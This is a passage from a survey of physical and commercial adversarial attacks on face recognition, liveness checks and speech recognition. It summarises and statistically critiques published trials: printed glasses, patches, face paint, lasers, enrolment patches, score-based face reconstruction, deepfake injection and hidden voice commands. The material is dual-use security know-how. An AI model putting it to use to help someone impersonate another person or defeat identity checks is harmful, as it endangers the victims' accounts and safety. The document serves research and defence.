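Printers and cameras cannot reproduce every shade. Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, studied face recognition in near-infrared light, which some access-control systems use because it works in the dark. They printed a scale of greys and photographed it with an infrared camera. Brightness ran from 0 to 255 in the file but only from about 40 to 180 in the photograph, or 55% of the range. Sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels also tend to disappear, because reproducing them requires a high-resolution printer and camera.

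The pattern is then worn on a moving face. The glasses slip, the head turns, the wearer steps closer and the light changes. In Croft and colleagues' tests on image files, a different crop was sometimes enough to make an attack fail, and every head movement changes the crop slightly.

In a physical trial, the attacker can limit the area that changes instead of how much each pixel changes. The frames in Cohen and Sharif's trial cover 8% of the image, and the pattern on them can use any shade the printer can produce.

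To make a pattern survive, attackers build the expected losses into the optimisation. They compute the average result over many simulated conditions, a method called expectation over transformation, and look for the pattern with the best average. Cohen and Sharif search for the pattern δ that maximises

E[ L( t₁(x + t₂(δ)) ) ] − w₁ × TV(δ) − w₂ × NPS(δ)

Here x is a photograph of the attacker, and L grows as the model's output gets closer to the answer the attacker wants. The function t₂ shifts, turns and rescales the glasses slightly and adds a little noise. The function t₁ changes the face and glasses together. Cohen and Sharif simulate this by fitting the glasses to several photographs of the wearer with different poses, distances and lighting. E is the average over these random changes.

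The other two terms penalise patterns that are hard to manufacture. The total variation, TV, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ [ (δ(i, j) − δ(i+1, j))² + (δ(i, j) − δ(i, j+1))² ]

It is low for smooth patterns. The non-printability score (NPS) adds a penalty for every pixel outside the printable range. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much these penalties count.

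In tests on files, the penalties barely affected impersonation, which succeeded 92.2% of the time without them and 92.0% with the weights that Cohen and Sharif chose. The averaging covers only the conditions that the attacker simulates. Cohen and Sharif let the glasses turn by up to two degrees and shift by up to two pixels, and most of their photographs are frontal, so the optimisation does not prepare the pattern for a wearer seen from the side.

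### Patterns worn on the face

Printed glasses are among the oldest of these attacks. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed computer-generated colour patterns on eyeglass frames. People who wore them evaded recognition or passed as somebody else, though the models they fooled are now a decade old. Later attacks reused the paper's penalties for sharp edges and unprintable colours.

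For the near-infrared version, three people wore glasses that Cohen and Sharif had computed with full knowledge of each of six research models. The models picked the most similar person from a gallery of up to about 360. They picked a wrong person in 98% of the photographs when the glasses were meant for evasion, and the chosen victim in 78% when they were meant for impersonation.

Impersonation results were almost all-or-nothing, which the average doesn't show. Of the 18 combinations of wearer, victim and model, 12 worked in all ten photographs and two worked in none. Ten photographs of the same person in the same glasses in the same dark room are nearly repeats, so the 180 photographs provide little more information than 18 trials would.

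The same glasses did much worse against models they were not designed to fool. One set of evasion patterns fooled a related model 98.8% of the time as files but only 63% as printed glasses. Against a model with a different architecture, the rate fell from 39% as files to zero as printed glasses. Printing and photographing weaken a pattern, so one that barely transfers as a file can fail completely when printed. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) report better black-box results in the same kind of light. They drew their patches in infrared-absorbing ink that people do not notice, and the patches succeeded in 82.46% of physical attempts on average, compared with 64.18% for earlier methods.

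Kaznacheev and colleagues printed their forehead pattern of grey blobs for a test in visible light. Ten people wore it and walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors, moving their heads by no more than 15 degrees. They had optimised the pattern using similarity scores from ArcFace, which matched the wearers with a wrong person in 63% to 72% of the video frames, depending on the light and the gallery. FaceNet, which was not used in the optimisation, mismatched them in 92% to 99% of the frames.

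Whether such a rate would hide anyone depends on how a system combines its frames. ArcFace still ranked the right person first in roughly a third of the frames, which may be enough for a surveillance system that raises an alarm on a single good match. The physical trial also lacked a control, since Kaznacheev and colleagues report no error rate for the same ten people with a bare forehead or a blank patch.

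The trial with the best controls used face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) optimised the colour, width and angle of stripes and chevrons simple enough to paint on by hand in five to ten minutes. Unlike the glasses, each pattern had to work on every face. Three painters applied the patterns to 20 people, who posed for 1,120 photographs in five head positions and at two distances. Each person posed with no paint, with a random pattern and with two optimised ones.

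Across ten open models, average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with the random pattern and 80.2% with the best computed one. In simulation, when Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to paint the computed pattern onto photographs, accuracy had fallen much further, to 26.2%.

Accuracy also varied widely between models. With the most effective pattern, it fell to 49% and 55% on two versions of FaceNet, but stayed above 90% on five of the ten models, including all three transformers. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which makes recognition easier. Even so, an evader who does not know which model is in use could not rely on the paint.

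### Attacks with light

*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that projects a computed pattern of light onto the attacker's face, leaving nothing on the skin. Preliminary experiments with 50 people found two open-source systems and one commercial system vulnerable. Anyone standing nearby would notice the projector, and later work has sought to use light that people cannot see.

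Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, mounted a small infrared laser on a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera. Many camera sensors respond to wavelengths somewhat beyond the red end of human vision, so the camera records a bright, ringed blur that bystanders cannot see. A moderate blur changes the embedding, while a strong one stops the system from detecting a face. A strong blur would therefore not help an attacker at a gate that opens only for a face it can check.

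A laser gives the attacker far less control than a printer because the blur always has the same general shape. When 15 attackers tried 190 brightness settings each against five random victims, none of the 2,850 attempts per victim succeeded against two of them, and at most 22 succeeded against any of the others. Wang and colleagues therefore simulate the blur beforehand to choose the best settings and attacker for each victim, and give an example of 80% success within eight seconds. That rate applies to pairs selected because the attack was likely to work, and an ordinary thief cannot choose whose face to start with. The attack also assumes that the camera is 20 to 60 centimetres away, which suits a door terminal but not a ceiling camera.

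The paper's abstract says the attack was tested against commercial face recognition models, but its ethics statement says all the experiments used open-source models. "Commercial" may refer to models that companies developed and then released, since the paper mentions Google's FaceNet and Facebook's DeepFace in this way. If so, the results concern published research models and are weak evidence about any product on sale.

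Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, put ultraviolet emitters on a hat. They model how the emitters sit around the curve of the head and use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose the distance, power and wavelength. The attack is meant to work from several angles without knowledge of the recognition model, and they report a substantially higher success rate than earlier methods in that setting.

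*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) tests a cruder attack, called AdvColor, in which the attacker holds up a printed portrait and shines coloured light on it. As with any good photograph, the main obstacle is the liveness check. Under the chosen light, 96% of the printed portraits passed that check, and 88% of the attacks succeeded against the whole system. The 88% figure is useful because most worn patterns have never been tested against a liveness check, but this trial also used open research models.

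| Trial | People | Position | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Sharif, glasses in infrared light | 3 | Frontal, one dark room | Six research models | 98% evasion, 78% impersonation |
| Wang and colleagues, laser glasses | 15 | 20 to 60 cm from the camera | Open models; abstract also says commercial | 80% in an example with selected pairs |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, forehead patch | 10 | Walking, head within 15 degrees | ArcFace and FaceNet | Wrong match in 63–72% and 92–99% of frames |
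| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, face paint | 20 | Still, five poses, two distances | Ten open models | Accuracy down from 99.5% to 80.2% |

Of these face trials, only the 2020 projector study clearly included a commercial system. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention that several painted participants could not unlock their own phones with Face ID, but they did not test this systematically, and the failures may just reflect a strict threshold.

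### Disguises made without computation

A computed pattern is only worth using if it works better than an ordinary disguise. To study ordinary disguises, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked six product designers how they would avoid recognition, without discussing what the technology could do. The designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 of them on themselves in 2021, and 19 of the 50 fooled every combination of camera and model in the laboratory.

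From these they made seven disguises that people could put on quickly. Three were snoods, tubes of thin stretchy fabric that the wearer pulls up over the face, printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The fourth was a pair of safety goggles, which they added after a researcher in dusty goggles failed to unlock a phone. The other three were glasses that shone light at the camera, a hat that flooded the face with white light and a cap that cast moving colours on it.

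Fourteen white participants first walked through a hall, a corridor and a mock access gate. At the gate, both models tested recognised everyone who wore no disguise. In the hall, where the camera hung high in a corner, and in the corridor, which had harsh spotlights, only one of the two models recognised more than 70% of the undisguised walkers. A poor view may be much of the reason a person evades a ceiling camera, and evasion rates measured at a well-lit gate understate the chance of escaping one.

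The main trial therefore used the gate, where recognition is easiest. It had 39 participants: 22 white people from Europe and the Middle East, 9 people from India and 8 from Nigeria. Each walked towards the camera without a disguise and then in each of the seven disguises, with the lights both on and off for those that had them. The system compared two frames per second with one good passport-style photograph of each participant and chose the identity that came up most often in the video. The researchers used only open-source models because they had promised to keep the participants' faces on their own computers.

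Newer models performed much better. For white participants in the lined snood, the most accurate older configuration identified 18%, and the most accurate one tested in 2024 identified 76%. These figures overstate how accurate the systems would be in use, because Petrelli and colleagues picked the best configuration separately for each disguise, which no operator could do. The figures also come from a gallery of only 39 people.

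The researchers then kept to one of the strongest newer configurations, built on a model called QMagFace, and added 3,000 strangers to the gallery. The table shows the share of people this configuration identified correctly.

| Disguise | White (22) | Indian (9) | Nigerian (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| Glasses, lights off | 81% | 100% | 88% |
| Glasses, lights on | 57% | 100% | 75% |
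| Hat with white light on | 24% | 89% | 75% |
| Snood with crosses | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| Snood with blobs | 30% | 75% | 38% |
| Snood with lines | 20% | 75% | 12% |
| Goggles | 24% | 11% | 12% |

With the original 39 faces in the gallery, the same configuration had identified 62% of the white participants in the lined snood and 50% of those in goggles. Adding strangers cut these rates to 20% and 24%, while the rate for bare faces barely changed. A half-covered face gives an embedding that matches its owner less closely, so a larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who matches better. Police and border galleries are far larger than 3,000, so the small galleries common in physical trials probably understate how well a disguise works against a search. This effect doesn't arise when a system checks a face against one claimed identity, because it compares the face only with that person's.

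The differences between the three groups are much less certain. In a group of eight, each person changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points, and the 12% for goggles represents one Nigerian participant. A standard 95% interval for one success in eight runs from about 2% to 47%. Even the 20% for the lined snood among white participants is compatible with a true rate between roughly 8% and 42%. Some videos also seem to be missing from the count, since 75% is not a possible share of nine people.

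Petrelli and colleagues conclude that light on the face hides white people's features and makes black people easier to recognise. The first claim fits the table, but the second does not, because the system identified 75% of the Nigerian participants when they wore the lit hat and 88% when they wore no disguise. That difference is one person, so the hat seems to have had little effect on this group.

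### Computed patterns against plain ones

In Petrelli and colleagues' first laboratory test, two of three painted make-up designs failed, as did a projection of another person's face and a mask that showed a false nose and mouth. Published studies had reported success with similar disguises. For one fabric mask with a computed pattern, Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a recognition rate of only 3.34% on a surveillance camera.

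The designers' versions imitated the originals without the computed pattern, so they do not show that the originals fail. Petrelli and colleagues infer that the published attacks worked because of the computation, not the make-up or the mask itself. The models and cameras also differed, so other explanations are possible, but controlled comparisons support the inference. In the face-paint trial, which kept the people, camera and models the same, random stripes raised the average error from 0.5% to 5.1%, and the best computed pattern raised it to 19.8%. Most of the increase therefore came from the choice of pattern.

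How much the computation adds depends on the model. On ArcFace, in a test on image files, a plain grey rectangle on the forehead succeeded 2.3% of the time, a picture of somebody else's forehead 5.7% and the computed patch 80.7%. On FaceNet, the picture of another forehead succeeded 68.2% of the time and the computed patch 86.4%. In a trial that used only FaceNet and had no plain control, one could wrongly attribute the whole effect to the optimisation, when a picture of another forehead achieves most of it. Even switched-off glasses slightly reduced recognition of Petrelli and colleagues' white participants, which is a reason to test the bare accessory every time.

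Success at evasion depends mainly on whether the attacker may cover their face. Petrelli and colleagues found that the disguises that worked in the laboratory hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while those that covered only the mouth and chin failed. Goggles hide the eyes and the bridge of the nose, require no knowledge of the model, and left 11% to 24% of people identified. In a separate trial by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, face paint left average accuracy at about 80%. The two trials used different models, galleries and scoring, so these figures can't be compared directly. However, Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint.

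Computing an adversarial input is worthwhile when a covered face would attract attention, or when the attacker wants to pass as a particular person. Petrelli and colleagues' disguises caused many false identifications, but the wearer could not choose whom they were identified as. The trials in which people successfully impersonated a chosen target involved few participants, at close range, and often relied on full knowledge of the model.

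A fixed frontal pose helps the attacker by keeping the pattern in the position it was optimised for, but it also gives the recogniser its best possible image. In impersonation, both effects depend on cooperating with the camera, which an impostor at a gate would do anyway. For evasion in a crowd, a trial with still, frontal faces could overstate or understate how well a disguise works. Petrelli and colleagues' trial with walking participants comes closest to that situation, but no trial has compared computed and plain disguises on people moving freely through a hall.

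### Sound in a room

A sound played in a room reaches the microphone many times, first directly and then as echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. If s is the signal sent to the loudspeaker, the microphone records

y[t] = Σₖ h[k] × s[t − k] + n[t]

or, in short, y = h ∗ s + n. The list h is the room's impulse response, the recording that a single sharp click would produce. The sum, called a convolution, adds up delayed copies of the signal, each weighted by the strength of its echo. Background noise is n. The loudspeaker and the microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and an attacker can include these effects in h. Distortion from a loudspeaker turned up too far does not fit the formula.

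For an altered recording, s = x + δ, and the room acts on both parts:

y = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + n

Speech recognition copes well with h ∗ x, the original speech with the room's echoes added, because people often speak in rooms and developers can train on such recordings. This training does not protect the attacker's perturbation δ from the echoes. At 16,000 values per second, an echo lasting half a second gives h 8,000 entries. DeepSpeech, the system Carlini and Wagner attacked, works with 50 slices per second, so this echo spreads a sound that the attacker placed in one slice over about 25 slices.

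Echoes also change the balance between frequencies. If one reflection travels 34 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives about a thousandth of a second later, in this example at 80% of the strength. At 1,000 hertz the two arrive in step and add up to 1.8 times the direct sound. At 500 hertz they are out of step and leave 0.2 times the direct sound. A perturbation that relied on the balance between these two frequencies now has the higher one nine times too strong relative to the lower. Moving the microphone a short way changes which frequencies the echo weakens.

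Background noise limits how quiet a perturbation can be. If a recording reaches the microphone at 65 decibels, a perturbation 31 decibels quieter, the average in Carlini and Wagner's files, arrives at about 34 decibels, close to the background noise of a quiet living room. In open air, sound loses another 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The attacker can make the perturbation louder, but then people in the room may hear it.

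As with glasses, the usual remedy is to average over simulated conditions. For a target sentence t, the attacker searches for the δ that minimises

E[ loss( h ∗ (x + δ) + n, t ) ] + c × ‖δ‖²

where the average runs over many impulse responses h and samples of noise n. The constant c sets how much quietness counts against reliability. A pattern that must work in many rooms has fewer fragile details to rely on, so it generally has to be louder.

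Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, were among the first to make adversarial audio that still worked when played aloud. They included simulated echoes and noise in the optimisation and limited the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers and microphones carry. When played through a real loudspeaker, the recordings made DeepSpeech output short phrases that they had chosen.

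Early attacks played through loudspeakers often needed measurements from the room. *Imperio*, by Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), removed that requirement by drawing impulse responses from many simulated rooms. Its recordings worked against Kaldi, an open speech recognition toolkit, in rooms the attacker had not measured, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. The method can also place part of the perturbation where louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask it.

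In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) took a small set of measurements of how loudspeakers, rooms and microphones distort sound, and adjusted the perturbation so that it did not depend too closely on any one measurement. Their attack on DeepSpeech succeeded about 90% of the time at distances of up to six metres. A version that listeners found much less noticeable kept that rate only up to about three metres. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore has to place the loudspeaker closer or accept more failures.

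These three studies attacked models older than the transformer-based recognisers that now top the accuracy rankings, so their success rates cannot be applied to current systems. Raina and colleagues' muting attack on Whisper targets a newer model and succeeds on audio files, but those results do not show whether so short a segment would still work when played through a loudspeaker with half a second of echo.

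## Tests of commercial face matching and liveness services

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on open models. Commercial face recognition is also easy to access, because many companies rent it from cloud services such as Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Tencent Cloud. A company's app sends the service two photographs and receives a score for how alike the faces are. Researchers can open an account and send their own photographs, including altered ones.

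### What an outsider sees of a service

Vendors keep the network secret, along with the formula that turns the similarity of two embeddings into a score, usually between 0 and 100, but they publish advice on which score should count as a match. For version 3.0 of the algorithm, Tencent Cloud's *CompareFace*, a documentation page from 2023, gives false match rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% at scores of 40, 50 and 60, and generally recommends 50. In version 2.0, the same error rates correspond to scores of 70, 80 and 90. A score of 65 is therefore a confident match in version 3.0 but a refusal in version 2.0. Older accounts that don't specify a version still get 2.0.

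Face++ warns customers that thresholds for one of its products do not automatically apply to its other products. A researcher who reports an attack therefore has to give both the product version and the threshold.

Vendors also limit how fast customers can send requests. Kaznacheev and colleagues list 20 requests per minute on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face and about three per second on Face++'s commercial plans. At those rates, the roughly 10,000 queries used to create their forehead pattern would take more than eight hours on Azure and just under an hour on Face++. The limits make such attacks slower and more expensive, but an attacker with a single target may be willing to wait.

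Like the laboratory attacks, most tests of matching services send image files straight to the matcher, without a camera or liveness check.

### A patch enrolled with the face

An attacker with an accomplice inside an organisation can tamper with the stored picture. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, designed a printed patch for the area around the eyes. The accomplice wears it while enrolling, and the system should then mistake anybody who wears the same patch for the accomplice. For an attacker a, an accomplice v and a patch p, an ordinary patch attack and this one try to raise different similarities:

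ordinary patch: similarity( f(a wearing p), f(v) )

enrolled patch: similarity( f(a wearing p), f(v wearing p) )

The enrolled version is much easier because both pictures contain the patch, which covers the features that networks rely on most to tell people apart. Chen and colleagues computed both kinds of patch on one small open model and tested them on other models. In the most extreme case, the ordinary patch succeeded 0.2% of the time and the enrolled one 97.78%.

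They then computed patches using five open models and tried them on five commercial services. For the digital test, they pasted a patch onto 500 celebrity photographs. For the physical test, five volunteers wearing printed patches each tried to pass as five accomplices, making 25 pairs. The accomplice's stored picture either had the patch pasted in digitally or showed the accomplice wearing it. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

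| Service | Threshold | Average score, digital | Accepted, digital | Accepted in person, patch pasted into stored file | Accepted in person, patch worn for stored photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 0.80 | 0.98 | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 0.62 | 0.89 | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 0.61 | 0.75 | 99.60% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 42.66% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
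| Huawei | 0.93 | 0.90 | 18.55% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The 25 pairs involve only ten people, so small differences between the services mean little, but the gap between ArcSoft and Huawei is too large to be due to chance. The Tencent result also depends on the threshold of 0.40, which corresponds to a false match rate of 0.1% for Tencent. Fewer attempts would have passed at the 0.50 that Tencent recommends.

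Chen and colleagues also tested three face recognition devices, all with liveness checks. Wearers could adjust the patch up to three times. The SenseTime device accepted 13 of the 25 pairs, the Hikvision device all 25 and the MoreDian device 5. (The paper gives the SenseTime result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When the wearers also wore a face mask, every device accepted all 25 pairs. The makers advertise that the devices recognise people in masks, but when someone wears both a mask and a patch, the devices have little besides the patch to compare.

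The trial had no control with a blank patch or a mask alone. In laboratory tests, Chen and colleagues found that covering the eyes and nose makes strangers' embeddings more alike, so some of the effect may come from covering the face rather than from the computed pattern.

The attack also depends on lax supervision at enrolment, since a clerk would notice a patch across the eyes. According to a user survey in the same paper, supervision is rare, and some systems let people upload their own picture. Tencent Cloud offers customers a quality control that considers whether the eyes and nose are covered, but it is off by default, so the same service may be more vulnerable with some customers than with others.

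### Average scores and pass rates

The average scores in the table do not reliably indicate how many patched faces each service accepted. Huawei's service gave these faces an average of 0.90 and accepted fewer than a fifth of them, while Face++ gave them an average of 0.89 and accepted them all. On Tencent's service, the average equalled the threshold, and 42.66% of the faces passed.

Several papers report only averages for commercial services. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits a portrait as its owner asks, for instance by adding glasses or lipstick, while moving its embedding towards that of another chosen person. The method uses impersonation to protect privacy, since a face search should then attribute the photo to the other person. On Face++ and on Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, the edited portraits received higher average scores than portraits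 edited with earlier methods, but the paper does not report how many passed either vendor's threshold.

*SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same two services and also reports only averages, which differ by at most 0.99 points from those of an earlier method, Adv-CPG. *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports averages of about 77.5 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. For comparison, Alibaba Cloud's guide to checking a face against an identity photo, *Face-ID comparison*, requires a score above 69.

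An average score of 63.0 on Aliyun could mean that no image passed the threshold of 69, if they all scored 63. It could also mean that about 91% passed, if those images scored just over 69 and the rest scored 0. On Face++, where Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 62, an average of 77.5 means that at least 41% of the images passed, and perhaps all of them. The Face++ result therefore points to a real weakness of unknown size, but the attack on Aliyun may have failed completely.

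Bao and colleagues' scores, which the paper compares with Adv-CPG's, also measure success at a different task. Their method changes how a face looks to people but keeps its embedding close to the owner's, so that the owner can still log in with the altered picture. A high score means that the service still recognised the owner, not that it mistook one person for another.

Such papers usually give pass rates for open models, but often at doubtful thresholds. *Flux-Guard* reports an average pass rate of 86.5% on celebrity photographs, at thresholds meant to accept 1% of strangers. At those thresholds, the models accepted the unaltered photographs as the target 10.4% of the time on average, and one model did so 23.1% of the time.

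*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods of this kind and found that ten used the same four thresholds, which date to at least 2021. Many of the methods also shrink the whole photograph to fit the network, instead of aligning and cropping it as usual. On whole photographs, these thresholds accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of strangers instead of 1%. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

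### Working out a face from its scores

*Breaking High Confidence* reports an attack on Amazon's Rekognition, for which Amazon advises police forces to require a score of at least 99 out of 100. Using 100 queries per victim, the attack reached that score in 92.8% of attempts on one collection of photographs, and in 95.24% and 96.87% on two others. An earlier method with the same number of queries succeeded 13.9% of the time at a lower threshold of 90.

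The attack exploits the information in each score. If all embeddings have length 1, comparing a query face with the victim's stored face gives approximately

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th query face and y is the victim's. The attacker computes xᵢ on a substitute model, which works because well-trained models arrange faces in similar ways. Each score then shows how far y extends in one direction. From 100 such scores the attacker estimates y, and a generator produces a face with roughly that embedding.

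An embedding typically has several hundred numbers, so 100 scores cannot determine it completely, but they can give a close enough estimate if the query faces cover the directions in which people differ most. In a test on an open model, with every other source of error removed, more than 97% of the estimates passed a threshold that accepts one stranger in a million. With the earlier method and all its errors, about 0.2% passed.

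Like other query attacks, this one requires exact scores against the victim's stored picture, and an app that uses Rekognition can withhold those scores. Still, the result shows that a very strict threshold does not adequately protect a service that reveals its scores.

An attacker can use a commercial face matching service to improve the odds of impersonating a victim without ever seeing a score against that victim. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) notes that companies often disclose whose face matching they use. The attacker buys access to the same service, studies how it arranges faces, and creates a small set of faces that together resemble as many people as possible. With 5 to 30 tries, these faces were accepted 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as those of ordinary strangers at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in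 100,000.

The absolute risk to any one account remains small. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of thirty random strangers gets past is about 0.3%, and an eightfold increase raises it to about 2.4%. The increase matters more for an attacker who tries thousands of accounts.

### Photo cloaking and its expiry

Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey protect people from face search by slightly altering, or "cloaking", their photos before they post them online. A company that collects a cloaked photo stores a misleading embedding, which should not match a later, unaltered picture of the same person.

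A cloak has to protect a photo for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The owner cannot update a photo that a search company has already saved, but the company can run a newer network on it at any time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues pointed out this imbalance in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) and found that later models could overcome cloaks made against earlier ones. A cloak that works against a commercial service when tested may therefore fail a few years later. An impersonator is in a better position because they need to fool only the current model and can test their attack on it shortly beforehand.

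Some cloaks may be weak from the start. Parlayıcı and colleagues protected images with a standard transfer attack, then put them through realistic alignment and cropping. The share that avoided recognition on open models fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. With a stronger attack they had developed earlier, the share fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer models not used to compute the attacks, alignment and cropping removed 90% to 98% of the standard attack's protection and 20% to 69% of the stronger one's.

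Most of this loss is avoidable. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in the optimisation, protection rose by 24 to 58 percentage points on the newer models and on a commercial system. Cloaking can still work against a current service, but the photo's owner cannot know for how long.

### Liveness services and deepfakes

Vendors also sell liveness checks as a service. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) built LiveBugger to test these checks with deepfakes, which are computer-generated pictures or videos of a real person. They chose six leading Chinese vendors and gave them code names. Each attack started with a single photograph of the victim and no knowledge of how the service worked.

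LiveBugger used six deepfake programs. Some put the victim's face onto a recording of somebody else, and others animated the victim's photograph with somebody else's movements. Li and colleagues sent the fakes directly to the services, so these were injection attacks. An attempt counted as a success only if the fake passed the liveness check, the face match and, at the two vendors that had one, a deepfake detector.

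The simplest type of check uses one still image. Five vendors sold it, and at two of them more than 95% of the best fakes passed. At two others, fakes passed more often than genuine pictures, with rates of 78% against 68% at the vendor called BD and 56% against 42% at TC.

The genuine pictures came from social media, not from a phone held up for an identity check, so poor lighting and odd poses may have lowered their pass rate at BD and TC. But pictures from the same collection passed 97% and 99% of the time at two other vendors, so they were usable in general. BD and TC may have been stricter about picture quality.

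A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues put each victim's face onto pictures that had already passed the same vendor's check, so the fakes inherited suitable lighting and poses. The genuine pictures were not selected this way. It is fairer to compare the fakes with the pictures underneath them, all of which had passed. In that comparison, swapping the face caused 22% of attempts to fail at BD and 44% at TC, so the checks were not more likely to accept a picture because it was fake. The pass rates of 78% and 56% are still valid measures of the attack, because a real attacker could choose the underlying pictures in the same way.

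Another type of check uses a short video in which the user does nothing in particular. At each of the five vendors that offered it, the most successful deepfake program passed at least 40% of the time, and at one vendor more than 90%. BD's deepfake detector performed especially badly, accepting only 37% of genuine videos but about 60% of the videos from one deepfake program.

Four vendors asked the user to read out random digits. Three of them checked the speech separately from the face, so a fake video with a synthetic voice laid over it could pass. BD advertised that it compared the lips with the sound, but it accepted videos in which the lips did not move. The fourth vendor, CW, did compare them and rejected all of these fakes. Li and colleagues then recorded a person reading the digits and used the recording to drive the fake videos, about 60% of which passed. Asking for longer strings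 of digits did not improve detection.

The last type of check requires movements, such as blinking or turning the head. Li and colleagues filmed volunteers making each movement, joined the clips in the order requested and used them to drive the fake. They tested only two vendors because a technical fault ruled out a third. Up to 80% of attempts succeeded against one vendor's service, whether it required one movement or four. Neither service detected the jumps between clips.

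The same kinds of check stopped most simpler attacks. When Li and colleagues submitted replayed pictures and videos to the still-image and silent-video checks at BD and TC, at most 4.9% passed. A further round of tests included a German vendor that had already passed a test for presentation attacks under an international standard. LiveBugger still got past the vendor's two checks 84% and 82% of the time. Good results against photos and replays did not predict how well a service would stop injected deepfakes.

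The pass rates are for the services alone, and an app that uses them can add its own protections. Li and colleagues therefore also attacked four apps that used these services, from an airline, an insurer, a finance company and a city government. Five volunteers opened accounts and gave permission, and the researchers got into all four apps by replacing the phone's camera feed with a fake video. The trial shows that the attack was possible in complete products, but with so few volunteers and no success rates, it doesn't show how reliably the attack worked.

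A demonstration app from another vendor resisted the attacks. It detected the joined clips by checking whether successive frames followed smoothly. A freshly recorded performance lowered the app's confidence that the video was an attack from 0.99 to about 0.5, close to its threshold, but the app still rejected it.

### Anonymous vendors and changing models

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors, which acknowledged the findings, and one vendor announced a project on deepfake detection. The paper refers to the vendors by code names, which protects their customers from people who might copy the attacks. The code names also prevent a bank from finding out whether its own supplier failed, and outside researchers from checking whether the supplier fixed the fault. Chen and colleagues named the five services they tested and gave the version of each, so other researchers can at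 least repeat the test.

Two tests of the same service may not test the same product, because a vendor can replace the network behind a service without changing its name. A success rate published before the change may not apply to the new network. Face++ advises customers to log the model version with every decision and to re-check their thresholds after each update. Researchers could similarly keep their adversarial images and resend them after an update to see which attacks the new model happens to stop and which still work.

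LiveBugger's rates are out of date for this reason and because deepfakes have improved. Face++ now describes a system that checks that the images come from a trusted camera, looks for presentation and injection attacks, and only then compares faces. A high match score should not override a failure in the earlier steps. Several services tested in 2022 lacked such protection against injected video. However, Face++ does not give an attack acceptance rate for its system.

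## Tests of commercial speech recognition and voice assistants

Companies rent out speech recognition as they do face matching, so researchers can send a service altered recordings and read the transcripts. Voice assistants are harder to test because the sound has to reach them through a microphone and they give no confidence score. Between 2016 and 2023, several groups still got such products to accept commands that most listeners could not make out. The makers have since replaced or updated the recognisers, so the success rates from those years do not measure how today's products perform.

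Attackers can hide a command in sound that people take for noise or music. They can alter recorded speech so that the system fails to recognize it, though people still understand it. They can also send a command as ultrasound or laser light, which people cannot hear but the microphone turns into an ordinary voice signal.

### Commands hidden in noise and songs

A recogniser discards much of the sound before its network sees any of it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KenKu*, write the most common way of computing speech features as

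features(x) = C log( B |Ax|² )

Here A splits each short slice of the recording x into frequencies. Taking the squared magnitude keeps the energy at each frequency but drops the phase, which is the position of each wave in its cycle. B sums neighbouring frequencies into bands. C compresses the result, and the system keeps only the first few values. Many different sounds therefore have nearly the same features. For example, playing a very short slice backwards does not change the energy at each frequency, but a recording made of reversed slices sounds odd to a person.

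In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues worked backwards from the features of a spoken command to a harsh, noise-like sound that Google Now, the forerunner of Google Assistant, still recognised. According to Wu and colleagues, people also recognised about half of these commands on average, and up to 94% in the worst case.

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid ten commands for each product, along with the wake word that makes the assistant start listening (such as "Echo" or "Okay Google"), in pop and soft music. Without access to the companies' models, they sent a company's transcription service about 1,500 recordings, trained a small model on the transcripts it returned, and used that model and an unrelated open one to compute the songs. They assumed that a company's assistant uses a recogniser similar to the one in its transcription service.

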